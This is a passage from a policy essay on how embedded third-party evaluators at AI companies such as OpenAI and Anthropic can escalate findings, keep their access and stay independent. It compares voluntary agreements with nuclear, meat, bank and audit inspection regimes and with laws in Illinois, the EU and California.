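With 39 "yes" answers, $\lambda$ is 0.65 and the estimate is 30%. The coins add a lot of noise, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 54%. With 600 employees and the same proportions, it would run from about 22% to 38%. The method therefore works better for surveying the whole research staff than a small team. In Boeing's survey, nearly three in ten respondents were worried about reporting pressure openly, which is why the question is worth asking.

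None of this protects an employee whom the host has already identified. The host could promise not to discipline anyone for talking to an evaluator until someone outside management, such as a member of the board's safety committee, has reviewed the case. If OpenAI had made this promise before October, Korbak could have given his side of the story to a reviewer before a guard walked him out, and OpenAI could have cited an independent judgement if the dismissal was justified.

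### Someone who has to answer

Charnock and colleagues describe four options for handling a finding that the host hasn't dealt with: having no formal procedure, or referring it to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body. They recommend that the developer make a named senior employee formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. The developer should also publish which recommendations it will adopt and its plan for doing so, and report on its progress.

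In the faulty test example, the named executive would have received the evaluator's own words instead of two lines from the team that built the test. The agreement could give that executive a week to fix the problem, dispute the finding in writing, or accept the risk under their own name. People are more careful about a risk when their name is on the decision. But the executive still works for the chief executive and may know how much the company wants the release.

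OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce lets disagreements go higher. They go first to Transluce's point of contact, then to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also get the complete, unredacted findings, so managers can't use redactions to keep anything from the board. These are good terms for an auditor of any kind.

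The procedure has two weaknesses. It covers disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions", which doesn't clearly include an alarming discovery. Transluce could probably interpret its right to raise concerns broadly enough to cover one, but the agreement would be better if it said that evaluators can take a serious finding to the committee on the day they make it. Transluce has also published no deadlines for the steps. If the contact, the executives and the committee each took a week, a dispute over access would use up half of a six-week stay. Faisal reported that when Apollo got less access than it expected, its head of research complained on social media. That is quick, but it's a bad way to report a weakness that others could exploit.

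A board committee is useful only if it is willing and able to overrule the company's managers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, notes that state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions, including how quickly to resume training after an incident. The group sees early warning signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising the oversight it should. As a critic of the restructuring, the group isn't neutral, but its concern applies to any part-time board that gets most of its information from management. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" between evaluators and boards. A committee would also need its own technical adviser, or it would have to ask the company's engineers whether the evaluator is right. At Anthropic, the equivalent body would be the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

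Charnock and colleagues propose taking particularly serious concerns to government if the company's own procedures have failed. An evaluator needs permission for this before the engagement starts, because a host is unlikely to grant it in the middle of a dispute. The agreement could name the agency and let the evaluator go there if the board hasn't acted within, say, ten days, or immediately if people are in danger.

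Finding an agency that can use the report is harder. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, so an evaluator could in principle use that route today. But the law defines these incidents mostly in terms of actual harm, stolen models and loss of control, so a faulty test for deception wouldn't qualify until something had gone wrong. Until an agency is responsible for taking reports of such problems earlier, an evaluator who has failed to persuade the board can do little except publish whatever the agreement allows.

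## Whether voluntary agreements can keep the safeguards in force

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can withdraw the invitation, so an evaluator who takes an alarming finding to the board, or publishes it over the company's objections, may never be allowed back. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for starting its pilots voluntarily, but this also means that nobody can force it to continue them.

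After an engagement ends, a court can still enforce a host's promise not to sue or its agreement that the evaluator may publish what it has already found. But the evaluators lose their access, private interviews and meetings with the board when their badges stop working, and a court would probably award them money rather than order the host to let them back in. Any safeguard that needs the host's continuing cooperation therefore depends on how strong the host's reasons are for staying in the agreement.

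Suppose that dismissing its evaluators would cost a host $50 million in lost trust. If a finding would delay a product by a week, at a cost of $10 million, the host would tolerate it. If a finding would delay the product by two months, at a cost of $90 million, dismissing the evaluators before they report it would save the host $40 million. A voluntary agreement could therefore survive many small criticisms and still fail at the first serious one. These figures are invented. Managers who care about safety, or who fear that their researchers would resign, would tolerate more. But the evaluators have to guess how much the host will tolerate, and may become cautious well before they reach that limit.

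The companies' written policies make leaving even easier. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate". Since each company decides what is appropriate, it could stop inviting outsiders without breaking any of these promises.

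Altman's September pledge of employee-like access was firmer than OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. But when OpenAI announced its pilots in November, it presented them as meeting the accord commitments, and Mowshowitz points out that it did not mention Altman's pledge. The only apparent consequence for OpenAI was a few days of bad press.

### Inspectors a company can't turn away

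Charnock and colleagues cite American nuclear, bank and meat inspection as precedents for embedded assessment. The working arrangements are similar, but the legal position is almost the opposite. A nuclear plant must give its resident inspectors unfettered access and rent-free office space. Bank examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Meat inspectors can enter any part of a packing plant "by day or night", and the plant can't sell its meat without their mark of approval. An AI company, by contrast, could lock METR out and still release a model the same day.

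These powers don't always prevent serious failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, while acid ate a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a steel lining about a centimetre thick remained. The commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that they did so in large part to spare the owner expense. The owner later paid $28 million and admitted that its employees had knowingly given the commission false information.

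Inspectors can also miss serious problems while they are on site. In 2007 an undercover investigator for the Humane Society filmed workers at a slaughterhouse in Chino, California, forcing cows to slaughter when the animals were too sick to stand. Federal inspectors were working at the plant at the time. The film led to the recall of 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest meat recall in American history.

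Bank examiners noticed many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

We hear much more about such failures than about the corroded parts that inspectors find in time, so these cases are a poor guide to how often inspection works. But they suggest that a legal right to enter an AI company wouldn't make its staff tell the truth, or make a regulator act on what its inspectors found. It would stop the company from shutting inspectors out after a harsh report.

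### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and its letter

According to the clauses Bak-Coleman quotes, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) requires that the company under assessment has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator has disclosed potential conflicts of interest. These clauses describe a finished evaluation, so they help readers judge a report but don't oblige a host to keep its evaluators.

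The AI Evaluator Forum names three early adopters of AEF-1, all evaluators: Transluce used the standard for an evaluation of how models behave towards people with mental health problems, METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio follows principles that expand on it in every model assessment. The checklist misses some relevant ties, though. Bak-Coleman notes that one of the people who wrote Transluce's evaluation had earlier consulted for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o the evaluation covered.

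Bak-Coleman also found that the clause on control covers only the company under assessment. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching the clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. The Forum's September letter closes this gap because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company. Unlike AEF-1 as quoted, the letter is also addressed mainly to hosts. It sets five conditions.

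1. Independence: evaluators keep editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with AI companies, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
2. Differing viewpoints: the host embeds several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to publish their disagreements. OpenAI's September principles also provide for several assessors, but Constantin reports that OpenAI expects them to take different parts of an assessment. If they do, no two of them may ever look at the same evidence and disagree about it.
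3. Transparency: the host limits its confidentiality agreements, and evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. The host may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Protection from retaliation: evaluators have some protection against lawsuits and funding that survives an unflattering report. The letter doesn't mention the simplest form of retaliation, which is to let the engagement lapse.
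5. Access: evaluators get what the host's "highly privileged employees" get, including private conversations with staff, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter binds no company, and its signatories acted in a personal capacity. Several of them run organisations that AI companies might invite to embed evaluators. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but lawmakers who later adopt them should also consult people who don't hope to work as evaluators inside OpenAI.

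### Where the other proposals disagree

OpenAI has moved closer to the Forum's position on publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contract terms that required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. The terms were also confidential, so the public would probably not have known if OpenAI had tightened them. By September 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI was speaking of requests for redaction. Under the terms of Apollo Research's pilot, as Mowshowitz quotes them, the company may ask to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable.

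The Forum would limit redactions more tightly, with a "time-limited redaction process". This could mean that the host must decide quickly what to redact, or that it must eventually publish the redacted passages. The second reading would be far more useful to the public. Most commercial secrets about a model lose their value within a couple of years, and a host would have less reason to hide evidence that it knew would come out. The Forum should say which reading it means.

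A less obvious disagreement is over who decides what assessors examine. OpenAI wants them to examine its safety cases, which it defines as structured arguments, built from specific claims about a model, that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Apollo Research also builds its assessments around developers' claims. This gives assessors something specific to test, and a company can't easily evade a claim that somebody has shown to be false. But a company can also make narrow claims that are all true. For example, it might claim that its monitors read every action its agents take on one network, and make no claim about its other networks.

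Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a company's claims and also to judge the company against regulations and industry best practice. Auditors would define their own measures instead of validating the ones the company picked. This approach is better for the public, but it is harder to carry out while nobody agrees on what best practice is. Charnock and colleagues hope that embedded evaluators will also find "unknown unknowns", which no list of claims would include.

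The proposals differ on access as well. The Forum starts from what a privileged employee has, and OpenAI from what it thinks each evaluation needs. To test its safeguards, for example, OpenAI proposes "grey box" access, which usually means partial knowledge of how a system works. Brundage and colleagues would match access to how sure the auditor has to be, which they describe with four AI Assurance Levels:

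- AAL-1: auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2: auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
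- AAL-3 and AAL-4: auditors take less and less on trust. At AAL-4 they monitor the company continuously and can rule out any significant deception by it. Neither level is feasible yet.

By these definitions, Transluce's six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models are close to AAL-1, and METR's standing team at Anthropic is probably nearer to AAL-2. If every report stated its level, readers wouldn't have to work it out from pages of terms. It would also be harder for a host to cut back its evaluators' access unnoticed, because the stated level would drop.

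### What the law now requires

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. From 2028, its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit ...". The audit covers the section of the law that requires developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore approve a company that met all of the section's requirements but had a weak framework.

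The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations. It allows exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

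The White House accord, as Anthropic describes it, contains only a pledge to work with independent outsiders.

| Provision | Demands independence? | Defines it? | Gives a right of access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for the annual audit | Not in the audit requirement quoted above | Not in that requirement |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for outside model evaluations | Not in the rule quoted above | Signatories promise suitable access, with little detail on what that means |
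| White House accord | Yes, as a pledge | Not as Anthropic describes it | Not as Anthropic describes it |

The Illinois law will change the host's position most, because a developer that falls out with its auditor will have to find another. An auditor will therefore have some power even without a right to particular records, since it can refuse to sign. But the word "retain" suggests that the developer will choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat's polluting plants had a similar duty, which did little to keep their auditors honest. A legal duty to have an audit preserves the evaluator's job, but a company can still give that job to somebody more agreeable.

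The EU's AI Act contains the closest equivalent to an inspector's power over AI. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the threat of that fine would be a much stronger reason to cooperate than a few critical articles. However, the power mainly covers the model, so an expert with access to the source code still wouldn't see how tired engineers handle alerts overnight.

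### Does embedding take the place of stronger oversight?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the arrangement may produce only the appearance of independence. In this account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures". METR's policy on conflicts of interest includes a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

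This argument is strong about appearances but weaker about conduct, since METR has published several conclusions that its hosts must have disliked. But the better the evaluator's reputation, the more a host gains from a narrow engagement. If METR spends three months on one training run and finds little wrong, many people will remember only that METR checked the company.

Embedding evaluators could also displace wider outside research. A company with evaluators on site can tell an academic who asks for data that experts are already examining it. The academic might have studied something the evaluators never considered, such as how a model treats people who write in a minority language, and might have published without asking anyone's permission. The Forum tries to prevent this in its letter by describing embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and broader access for researchers,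 not a replacement. That position is right, but a company can accept the evaluators and still disregard it.

Research on other industries partly supports these worries. In experiments by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019), relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter environmental laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, which is what the Forum wants AI companies to do. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from its good reputation without doing much to earn it.

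The best reply comes from Brundage and colleagues, who argue that early norms form a kind of "soft law" that affects what later, more formal oversight can realistically require. Nobody yet knows how to run an inspectorate for AI companies. The pilots may show whether an evaluator can learn anything useful in six weeks, how many redactions a host needs, and whether staff will talk to the evaluator. A legislature that wanted to act in 2028 could copy terms that had worked, and would be less likely to believe a company that called them impossible.

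American auditing is good evidence for both sides. It includes a clear case of a voluntary arrangement failing when it began to matter. For 25 years before 2002, the accounting profession largely oversaw itself, writing the auditing standards and having the big firms review one another's work. None of the biggest firms ever failed such a review, and Arthur Andersen passed one by Deloitte a few weeks after the collapse of its client Enron. The profession also paid for a Public Oversight Board to oversee this system. In 2000 the board began special reviews of whether the firms were following independence rules, and the profession's main association refused to pay for them.

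The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system, which had not made auditors trustworthy, with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a public body that can inspect and punish audit firms. Self-regulation had still produced methods worth keeping, and in 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing standards as its starting point.

Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some foreign governments barred the new board's inspectors, which let Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compare foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that weren't. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. But public oversight had problems too. KPMG hired people from the board and used confidential information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine, and it paid a $50 million penalty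 in 2019.

So the reply is right that voluntary work can prepare the ground for law, but in auditing the law came only after a scandal had ruined many investors and employees. Brundage and colleagues observe that oversight in many industries began only after major disasters, and they rightly want oversight of AI to begin before one. There is little sign so far that embedding has held back legislation, but it is too early to say more, since Illinois passed its law before the September pledges and the law's audits haven't started.

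Bad terms in soft law can also end up in legislation. Constantin notes that Altman has argued for a federal framework built on safety cases. If legislators modeled such a framework on OpenAI's pilots, they might copy the list of employees whom evaluators may speak to without involving the company. Evaluators who accept a weak term to get started should therefore say publicly that they consider it weak. Apollo Research can do this because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work.

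### Making it expensive to leave

A government can put pressure on those who refuse access even where its inspectors have no right of entry. For years China would not let the American audit board inspect Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove a company from American stock exchanges if the board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In 2022 the Chinese authorities allowed the inspections, and the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. Governments could apply similar pressure to AI developers by refusing to buy models from any that had dismissed its evaluators without good reason. Governments are large customers, and they wouldn't need a new inspectorate to do this.

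Hosts and evaluators can keep some of the safeguards in force by agreement. An agreement could run for a fixed term of at least a year and require three months' notice to end it early, during which the evaluators would keep their access. If the host ended it early, the evaluator could publish the date, its unfinished work and whether it had already sent the host a critical draft. This would help outsiders judge whether the dismissal was a response to criticism, though it wouldn't force the host to readmit anyone.

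A company could also write the arrangement into its published safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a product, and a company could still withdraw the commitment. But it would have to do so publicly and explain why, and anyone could compare the explanation with the evaluators' last report.
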